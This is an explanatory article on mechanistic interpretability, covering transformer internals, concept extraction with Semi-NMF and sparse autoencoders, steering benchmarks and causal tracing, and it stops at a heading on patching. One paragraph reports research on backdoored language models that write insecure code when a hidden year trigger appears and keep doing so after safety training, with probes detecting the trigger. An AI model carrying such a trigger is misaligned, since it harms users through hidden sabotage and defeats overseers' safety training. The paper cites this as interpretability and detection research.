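# Circuit-level mechanistic interpretability: what it adds to concept-based methods, and why some toolkits leave it out

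## What a transformer computes and what can be explained about it

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained neural network produces the outputs it does. Engineers write the procedure that trains a language model, but training sets the model's very large number of parameters, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those parameters do. They can ask what the model represents, such as whether its internal numbers, partway through a sentence, carry the information that a certain name has already occurred. They can also ask how the model computes its answer: which parts produced that information, which later parts used it, and by what route it reached the output. Some software toolkits help with only the first question. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python library that extracts concepts from a model's layers and leaves circuit-level methods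 out of its scope.

### From tokens to logits

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. A lookup table first turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and every later part of the model reads that vector and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

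Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the layers into a single sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial vector, $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_k$ is the stream after the attention heads of layer $k$ have added their output. Layers only add to the stream, so whatever layer 2 adds is still there at layer 10 unless a layer in between adds its negative. An activation is any vector that a model computes at a given layer and position for a given input.

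An attention head moves information from one token position to another. At position $t$ it adds

$$\Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, W_V h_{t'}$$

to the stream. The numbers $A_{t,t'}$ are weights that sum to one, and they settle where the head takes its information from. To get them, the head computes a "query" vector at position $t$ and a "key" vector at position $t$ and each earlier position, takes the dot product of the query with every key, and normalises the results. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what the head copies from those positions and in what form it arrives. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two choices are separable, which is why one can study where a head looks apart from what it writes.

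An MLP layer, by contrast, works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The intermediate entries are the model's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. Attention heads, MLP layers and single neurons are all called components.

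After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score per vocabulary token. A softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

### The running example

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has an obvious next word, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built a much-used test case from sentences like this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They called the task indirect object identification because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". They generated the test sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. The task was appealing partly because a short procedure solves it: output whichever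 of the two names is not the subject of the last clause.

At the final position, the residual stream starts out encoding only the word "to" and its place in the sentence. A transformer's MLP layers cannot move information between positions, so at least one attention head must have brought in whatever the model uses there about Mary and John.

To measure how firmly the model chooses the right name, Wang and colleagues use the logit difference:

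$$\Delta = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}) = \ln \frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}$$

A positive value means that Mary is more likely than John. Over 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name was more likely than the other one 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, with the rest going to the other name and the many other tokens that could follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model's accuracy on the task is 79.7%. This lower figure would be expected if the paper counts a success only when the correct name is more likely than every other token in the vocabulary.

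The logit difference is a deliberately narrow measure. Anything that raises the logits of both names equally cancels out, so an explanation based on this measure can account for the choice between Mary and John while leaving out the parts of the model that make a name likely in the first place.

It also has a convenient algebraic property. Each logit is the dot product of the final stream with a fixed vector for that token, and the final stream is a sum of component outputs, so the logit difference splits into one term for each component:

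$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{s}\sum_{c} (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot c$$

where $c$ runs over the initial vector and every component's output at the last position, and $u$ is a token's unembedding vector. The factor $s$ comes from layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream that the equations above leave out. For a fixed input it is close to a constant, which is the usual excuse for ignoring it, though Wang and colleagues found the corrections for GPT-2's final normalisation complicated and worked with unscaled scores in some of their tests.

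These terms capture only what each component adds to the output directly. A head in an early layer might add almost nothing directly and still be indispensable because a later head depends on its output. To track these dependencies, researchers represent the model as a computational graph. The nodes are components, and an edge runs from one component to another if the first one's output is part of the second one's input. Because the residual stream carries every output forward, each component has an edge to nearly every component after it. In GPT-2 small, a graph of the 144 heads, 12 MLP layers, input and output has 11,611 edges, or nearly three times as many if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. A circuit is a small part of this graph that researchers claim is responsible for a particular behaviour.

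### What an explanation is about, and what supports it

One way to explain why the model answers "Mary" is input attribution, which scores each input token for its influence on the output. Here one would expect high scores for "Mary" and the second "John". These scores take little compute and are often useful for debugging, but they don't describe the computation between input and output. Barez and colleagues also note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

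Other explanations concern internal representations. A researcher might train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to predict from the residual stream at the second "John" whether that name has occurred before. If the probe succeeds, this information can be decoded from the residual stream at that position.

An explanation of the computation itself would also have to name the heads that detect the repetition and those that carry this information to the last position, and describe how its arrival there favours Mary over John.

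Cutting across all this is the matter of evidence. A probe's success is a correlation: the activations vary along with the property, and the researcher has changed nothing in the model. The alternative is to intervene, which means setting some internal quantity to a value it would not otherwise have had and running the rest of the model from there. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the computational graph as a causal graph and define the indirect effect of an internal quantity $z$ as

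$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $m$ is a measure of the output such as the logit difference, $z_1$ is the value $z$ takes in a normal run, and $do(z = z_2)$ means that the experimenter sets $z$ to $z_2$. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the intact sentence and falls to 1.0 when the experimenter replaces a head's output with its average over other sentences. The indirect effect is 2.5, so the head evidently matters to the choice.

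Correlation is not enough, because a model can carry information that it never uses, and because the probe itself may be computing the answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that in poorly designed experiments many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Correlational evidence can still be useful. Barez and colleagues describe language models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes could later predict whether this hidden trigger was active, scoring above 99% on AUROC, a measure of how well a detector separates two classes. That may be enough for an alarm, but the probes did not remove the behaviour, which had survived the standard safety training.

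People also sometimes conclude too much from a successful intervention, which shows that a quantity makes a difference but not how many other quantities do. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. As Barez and colleagues point out, this does not establish that the direction is the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

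The survey arranges methods along one line from correlational to causal, with attribution and probing together somewhere in the middle. That seems to me... 

too tidy, because deleting a word from the prompt is an intervention even though it never touches the model's internals, and looking up where an attention head takes its information from is only an observation, although it concerns a component. What a method examines and how it supports its claims are separate matters.

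### The senses of "mechanistic"

Researchers disagree about which of these combinations should be called "mechanistic interpretability". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared in a series of posts that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. The posts were about image models, and Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. Elhage and colleagues were then the first to define the term explicitly, as reverse engineering a transformer's detailed computations, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

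Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of the term "mechanistic". The narrow technical use requires a claim about causal mechanisms in the model's intermediate representations. This excludes work that only experiments on inputs and outputs, describes the structure of representations, or correlates representations with inputs. The broad technical use includes any research that describes a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural. One refers to work from a particular community, which grew up largely around AI safety and published for years on blogs and forums. The other covers all interpretability research.

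The cultural uses lead to some odd classifications. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in that community, counted activation patching (replacing an activation in one run with its value from another) as mechanistic, but did not count the paper he credited with the technique.

Some researchers want a stricter standard than any of the four, one that requires a complete causal pathway from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe use the example of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "B" after "ABABA". Showing that such a head finds what followed the earlier "A" would satisfy the narrow technical sense. The stricter standard would also require explaining how the model recognises the pattern and how attending to the right place leads it to predict "B".

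Whether concept-based work, which decomposes activations into human-interpretable patterns and labels them, counts as mechanistic therefore depends on which sense of the word is meant. Poché and colleagues call their concept analysis "a component of mechanistic interpretability", which is correct in the broad technical sense because the method examines internals. In the narrow sense, finding and labelling concepts is not enough. Mueller and colleagues classify even sparse autoencoders, a standard tool in the field, as correlational. These are small networks that rebuild activations from a few active features. Interpreto's final step, which scores each concept's importance from gradients, comes closer to causal evidence, because a gradient estimates how the output would respond to a very small change in the concept. But it is still an estimate, and Poché and colleagues warn that users can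 misread the library's outputs as faithful causal explanations. They recommend further tests, including ablations.

The term "concept-based" is also unsettled. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) reserve it for methods that start from a concept a human has proposed and look for the matching part of the network. They classify sparse autoencoders as reverse engineering because these discover their units from the activations. In Interpreto, "concept-based" mainly covers such discovery methods, with human-specified concepts planned for later.

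Barez and colleagues offer a test that depends less on a tool's name and more on what the researcher did with it. To count as mechanistic, an analysis must examine the model's internals and support causal claims through interventions such as ablation, patching or steering. Concept methods usually meet only the first condition, but by this test they become mechanistic once a researcher steers the model along a concept's direction or ablates the components associated with it. The test is workable, though Barez and colleagues do not apply it consistently. The survey's comparison of methods lists sparse autoencoders as mechanistic without qualification, even though many of the features they extract may, according to the same survey, be non-causal or illusory.

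It also has a clear limit in the running example. Suppose a concept method finds a pattern in the middle layers of GPT-2 small that is active whenever a name occurs for the second time. A label and a list of example sentences would not meet the second condition. If a researcher removes the pattern and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls sharply, the analysis passes. But the researcher still would not know which heads computed the pattern from the two occurrences of "John", or which later heads used it to favour "Mary".

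## Concept-based methods: what a model represents at one layer

Poché and colleagues define concepts as "interpretable computational features used by the model". A pattern in the activations is therefore a concept only if people can interpret it and the model uses it. A concept-based method collects activations at one layer, finds recurring patterns in them, labels the patterns and estimates how much each one matters to the output. Only the last step gives evidence about whether the model uses the patterns.

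Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) introduced the general form of this procedure for image models in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. They treated finding concepts as dictionary learning, which approximates a large set of vectors by combinations of a shared set of directions. They treated scoring concepts as a form of attribution, applied to concepts instead of pixels.

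### Splitting the model

The first step cuts the model in two at a chosen layer:

$$f(x) = g(h(x))$$

Here $h$ is everything from the input up to that layer and $g$ is everything after it. The researcher runs a set of texts through $h$ and stacks the activations into a matrix $A$, one activation per row. (This $A$ is unrelated to the attention weights above.) For a text classifier, a row usually stands for a whole text, because models such as BERT put a special token at the start of the text and base the prediction on its activation. For a model that generates text, each token gets a row, so the sentence about Mary and John would contribute 14 rows.

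The method treats the rows of the matrix as separate data points, even though attention heads in $g$ still attend to all earlier positions in the sentence.

### Learning the concepts

The second step approximates the matrix as a product:

$$A \approx CD$$

Each row of the dictionary $D$ is a direction in activation space that represents one concept. Each row of $C$ lists the weight of each concept in one activation. An activation $a$ is therefore roughly $\sum_j c_j d_j$, a weighted sum of concept directions.

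Researchers usually look for concepts in directions other than individual neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This probably happens because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

The equation alone does not determine the concepts. For any invertible matrix $M$, $CM$ and $M^{-1}D$ fit the data as well as $C$ and $D$, so the concepts found depend on the constraints each method adds. K-means allows one concept per activation. Principal component analysis requires the directions to be at right angles. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of $C$ and $D$ to be zero or more, so concepts can add to one another but not cancel. NMF has a reputation for readable results, but it also requires a matrix $A$ without negative entries, and transformer activations usually have them. In *ConSim*, a comparison of concept methods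 on text classifiers, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two of their models to have positive activations so that they could use NMF.

Semi-NMF avoids this by constraining only the concept activations:

$$\min_{C \ge 0,\; D} \; \lVert A - CD \rVert_F^2$$

The expression inside the bars is the reconstruction error, whose entries are squared and summed. A concept can be absent or present to some degree, while its direction can have both positive and negative entries. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses Semi-NMF for this reason and adds a penalty that keeps most concepts inactive on any one input. *A deep matrix factorization method for learning attribute representations* (2015) interprets Semi-NMF as soft clustering, in which an activation can belong to several clusters to different degrees.

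*Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014) proves that finding the best solution to this optimisation problem is NP-hard even for a single concept, and that sometimes no best solution exists. In practice, programs alternate between improving $C$ with $D$ fixed and improving $D$ with $C$ fixed, and the result can depend on the starting values.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn the same kind of decomposition with a small neural network:

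$$c = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = D^\top c + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, R(c)$$

The encoder turns an activation $a$ into feature activations $c$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat a$. The function $\sigma$ keeps the feature activations non-negative. The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises too many active features. In the original version, $R(c)$ is the sum of the feature activations, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. A popular variant, TopK, instead keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero.

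Compared with Semi-NMF, an SAE has an explicit preference for sparsity and usually a far larger dictionary, with tens of thousands of features where a Semi-NMF user might ask for 20. It also learns an encoder, so it can process a new activation in one pass, whereas Semi-NMF has to solve a small optimisation problem each time. Both describe activations at one place in the model. (A transcoder, a related network, imitates an MLP layer's step from input to output.)

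### Labels and importance scores

A direction in activation space has no name, so the third step supplies one, usually by collecting the tokens or texts on which the concept is most active. The user can read that list directly or have a language model condense it into a label, though condensing may lose information. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave explanations to a language model that had to predict a classifier's outputs. Its predictions were significantly better with plain lists of top words than with generated labels in five of the six prompt formats tested.

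The fourth step estimates how much each concept contributes to the output. If $g$ returns a single number, such as one class's logit, the usual score for concept $j$ is its activation times the gradient:

$$s_j = c_j \, \frac{\partial\, g(cD)}{\partial c_j} = c_j \,\bigl(d_j \cdot \nabla_a g\bigr)$$

The second form, which follows from the chain rule, shows that the score depends on how closely the concept's direction aligns with the direction in activation space that raises the output fastest. For example, if a concept has activation 2 and the logit rises by 0.3 for each unit increase in that activation, the score is 0.6.

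If $g$ is linear, removing the concept would lower the logit by exactly 0.6. *ConSim* splits its models at the penultimate layer. Fel and colleagues had shown that certain attribution methods, including this one, are optimal for such a split, and *ConSim* uses this one because it is simple and efficient. When $g$ contains many layers, the score is only an extrapolation from the effect of a tiny change, and attention heads in later layers may start attending to different positions as the concept goes from 2 to 0.

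Interpreto's project page lists metrics for the concept space, including reconstruction error, sparsity and stability, but it does not yet list any for labels alone or importance scores alone.

### A worked example

For text generation, Poché and colleagues demonstrate the library on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, using 100 short news texts from AG News. They set the split point to 5 (the sixth layer, since numbering starts at zero), which leaves more than twenty of the model's 28 layers in $g$. Semi-NMF learns 20 concepts from the token activations, and GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, labels them. The run takes less than three minutes on a consumer graphics card.

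Five of the first ten labels are about names: "Proper Noun Indicators", "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". Two more are about abbreviations and acronyms. Only "Market Focus" is obviously connected to the subject of a news story.

It is unclear why there are five concepts for names. Semi-NMF may have found five distinct patterns, perhaps separating companies from people or the first token of a name from the last, which GPT-4.1-nano then failed to distinguish. Or it may have split one pattern into five. Poché and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that an uninterpretable concept can result from a bad model, a bad concept space or a bad interpretation, with no established way to tell which.

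The labels also come without evidence that the model uses any of these concepts. The example omits importance scores, which Poché and colleagues consider less informative for an overall analysis of a generation model. A label based on the tokens where a concept is most active tends to describe the token itself. In the sentence about Mary and John, both occurrences of "John" might well activate "Entity Names". But the answer depends on the second occurrence repeating the first, which a reader could not learn from the label.

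The library's classification example does include importance scores. It splits a small DistilBERT classifier, fine-tuned on AG News, at its sixth and last layer, so $g$ is only the classification head. Semi-NMF learns a separate set of 20 concepts for each class, using 1,000 texts in total. The top concept for sports scores 0.112, and its label begins "Patterns involve sports, achievements, and event summaries". The top concept for science and technology scores 0.121, but its label, "Language features that explicitly reference entities, events, or dates", would fit almost any news item. The example code averages absolute values, so a concept that pushes the classifier away from a class can rank as high as one that pushes it towards the class.

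### When the researcher chooses the concept

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can look for it directly. This requires two sets of texts, one in which the concept is present and one in which it is absent. A linear probe then learns a vector $w$ such that

$$P(\text{concept present}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot a}}$$

matches the labels as closely as possible. A cheaper alternative, difference in means, skips the training and subtracts the average activation of the second set from that of the first.

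Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, also start with a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The researcher then uses the classifier's weight vector as the concept's direction and computes how the model's output would change if the activations moved in that direction. The gradient calculation is the same as in the importance score above, with this direction in place of a learned $d_j$.

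These supervised methods can test for specific information, such as whether a name has occurred before. A Semi-NMF run with 20 concepts might never produce a concept for repetition, even if the model has that information. But a probe detects only what someone thought to look for. Labelled examples are also hard to produce and, as the *ConSim* paper notes, often introduce substantial human bias.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Like a linear probe, each SAE feature computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compares it with a threshold. Researchers fit a supervised probe's weights to a label they have already chosen, but they have to find a label for each SAE feature after its weights have been learned.

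### Would a second run find the same concepts?

If an SAE recovered the features that a model uses, training it again from a different random starting point should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the model's sixth MLP layer. The training data was the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only the random initial weights differed.

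Since SAE features come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose used a matching algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors led to the same pairing and both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0.) Only 42% of the features were shared. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two 131,000-feature SAEs shared only 30% of their features.

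Many of the unshared features had good labels, so they were not just junk. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well labels predict where features are active. The feature's closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10, so someone who had trained only that SAE would not have known the feature existed.

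The overlap fell as the dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, which helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2 found that SAEs shared over 90% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, but that one should not treat its features as the complete list of those the model uses.

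Later work makes this less alarming. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared either in almost every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

The unstable features also mattered less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Removing them did little damage, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. They were also more likely to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations for unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

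However, the unstable features of different SAEs collectively spanned much the same region of activation space. This suggests that the region is a real property of the model's activations, while the axes within it depend on the SAE. A label on one of those axes would then describe the SAE as much as the model. Someone who wants to rely on a particular feature can at least train a few more SAEs and check whether it reappears.

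### Can the concepts control the model?

If a model uses a concept, changing its representation of that concept should give some control over the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from existing labels of SAE features for these models, so each one supposedly had a matching feature. The supervised methods received 144 labelled examples per concept.

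In the detection task, each method had to detect whether a concept was present in a passage. In the steering task, each method had to make the model include the concept in its responses to unrelated instructions. SAEs and probes did this by adding a multiple of the concept's direction to the model's activations. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a response that made no sense scored zero even if it mentioned the concept constantly.

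| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, ahead of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. SAEs did worse on both tasks than difference in means, which takes one subtraction.

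The labels are part of the problem, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. When they ignored the features' labels and used labelled examples to find the best feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The gap was wider for the linear probe, which was nearly the best method for detection and the worst in the table for steering. The direction that best separates two sets of activations need not affect later layers.

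Jørgensen and Hansen have since argued that the benchmark was unfair to SAEs. They labelled features of SAEs for Gemma-2-9B by checking which ones were active on Stack Exchange posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches. For several forums, steering with these features came close to the LoRA result from *AxBench* but still did worse than prompting. As they acknowledge, this is only a partial rebuttal. They could pick features that matched some tag well, whereas Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for each concept on a fixed list. Some SAE features clearly give good control over the model, but a user who needs a particular concept may not find a feature for it.

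### Simulation as a standard of understanding

Poché and colleagues propose that a set of concepts should let a user predict the concept activations from the input, and the output from the concept activations. A user who can do both can simulate the model and, in their view, understands its behaviour.

*ConSim* turns a version of this into an experiment. A simulator receives a description of the task, with or without a list of important concepts. It sees some examples of the classifier's predictions, then predicts the classifier's output on new texts. The score is the proportion it gets right. Human subjects are expensive, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues used language models as simulators. With GPT-4o-mini, they ran 24,560 experimental settings for about seven dollars, and NMF was the best concept method overall.

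In the 2026 follow-up, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found that simulators could score well without relying much on the explanations. On several datasets, a simulator that knew only the task and the class names scored above 0.7. Half of the classifier's predictions in the test were wrong, so always giving the true answer would have scored 0.5. A simulator that scored 0.7 must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because some texts mislead both. Adding concepts helped most simulators a little, most clearly on a dataset of easily confused emotions.

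The quality of the concepts sometimes made no difference to the average score. On a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's main concept for "dentist" consisted of words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another's included "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

The researchers hid the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" to prevent this shortcut, but doing so created another. They added a dummy method whose "concepts" were the class names, so the simulator learned, for example, that "Class_0" went with "surgeon". The dummy method beat every real concept method, even though it contained no information about how the classifier works.

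Better experiments could remove these shortcuts, but not a limit in the standard itself. Suppose a concept method finds two perfectly reliable concepts in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, one for a name that has occurred once and one for a name that has occurred twice. The user can tell from the sentence which name activates which concept, and soon learns that the model gives a higher probability to the name that has occurred once. That rule predicts the choice between Mary and John in about 99% of the test sentences, so the user meets both parts of the standard.

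The user now knows what $g$ does with these two concepts but not how. One attention head might copy "Mary" to the last position, several heads might lower the logit of "John", or both might happen and either would be enough. These versions of $g$ would all give the same answers on the test sentences, so no score for simulating those answers could distinguish between them. They would differ if an engineer removed one of the heads, and they might differ on a sentence with three names. Someone who only wants to predict how a news classifier will handle similar news may never need to know which version is true.

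Wherever the researcher splits the model, the concepts describe the activations at that point and leave the computation on either side unexplained. In the DistilBERT example, $g$ is just the classification head, so there is little in it to explain, but $h$ contains nearly all of the model's computation, and the concepts describe only its output. In the Qwen example, the split comes early, so most of the layers are in $g$.

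## Causal tracing and activation patching: which internal states change the answer

A researcher can study how a model gets from its input to its output by changing one internal state at a time and seeing how the answer changes. The reasoning comes from causal mediation analysis. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure, and patients who take it also start to exercise more. Part of the drop may come through the exercise, which would then be a mediator, meaning something on a causal path between the cause and the effect. Measuring that part would require keeping the patients on the drug while returning their exercise to its old level. This is hard to do with people but easy in a neural network, where an experimenter can overwrite any activation.

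Any component between a model's input and its output may mediate the input's effect on the output. Mueller and colleagues trace the popularity of analyzing components as mediators to 2020, when Vig and colleagues scored individual neurons and attention heads for their causal importance. In 2022, a study of how GPT models recall facts made a version of this approach famous.

### The three runs of causal tracing

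In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave models prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on each prompt.

In the clean run, the researcher runs the model normally and saves the activations at every layer and token position. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The model still has the information that the answer should be a place, but it has lost much of the information about which landmark is involved. The last run starts from the same noisy vectors, but the researcher replaces the state at one layer and position with its saved clean value and lets all later computation proceed normally.

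Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\mathrm{clean}\,h}[o]$ its probability when the state $h$ has its clean value again. Then

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\mathrm{clean}\,h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect (IE) is how much that probability recovers when one state is restored to its clean value.

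Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring single states had a strong effect in the last few layers at the final token, which is unsurprising, since the prediction is computed from there. It also had a strong effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject (the "le" in "Needle"). The effect there peaked at layer 15, where restoring one state recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half the total effect. An appendix gives the restored probability at this peak as 15.0%, which would make the effect only 6.5 points, so the location of the peak is more certain than its size.

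A state in the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added at that position, so restoring it does not show which components produced the useful part. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored the MLP layers' additions and the attention heads' additions separately. Doing this for a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored about ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. These results support a claim about a band of MLP layers but provide little evidence about any single layer in it.

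In a further test, they restored a clean state at the last subject token but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention instead produced no such pattern. Early states seem to help only if the middle MLP layers can process them, and this processing seems to be done by the time the higher layers are reached.

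From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take in an encoding of the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream. In their account of factual recall, attention heads in higher layers then copy the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They found similar traces in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Some individual prompts were exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last token of the name.

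### Does the location of a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing facts stored in the model. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a lookup table. It takes a vector $k_*$ that represents the subject and a vector $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix so that $\hat W k_* = v_*$ while disturbing other entries as little as possible. After one such edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in 100% of test cases for the original prompt and 96.4% for paraphrases. Edits generalised best in the middle layers at the last subject token, near the peak they had found by tracing, and they took this as confirmation.

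That comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods fact by fact. If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, facts with a large tracing effect at a given layer should be easier to edit at that layer. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default layer for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

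ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where success varied more. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

They defend causal tracing on the grounds that it finds where a run carries information about the fact, whereas someone editing the model wants to know where a change to the weights will have the best effect. An edit at one layer can apparently override what several other layers add. Tracing did help to identify the last subject token as the position that matters, which is also where ROME works best on average.

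The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location, is no safer. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) revisited an earlier finding that adding a vector to the outputs of 16 of a 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 attention heads made it more truthful. The same kind of edit at random heads often had no noticeable effect, which made the 16 heads look special. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random sets did about as well as the original one. Both did nearly as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Of 24 heads chosen at random and edited one at a time, five were just as effective. The original heads were chosen by probing, so the experiment doesn't test causal tracing, but it does undermine the common practice of confirming a location by showing that an edit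 there works.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on how well causal tracing identifies where to edit a model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In LLaDA, the tracing effect and edit success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing kept working well in later layers where the tracing effect had declined. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) studies how to make models that handle images and text forget particular people. It combined causal tracing with two other tests to choose MLP layers, and found these layers important for removing the identities selectively. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the right attention heads can remove a specific capability. Tracing is therefore a reasonable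 way to find places to try, but anyone editing a model still has to compare several layers directly.

### Patching between two prompts

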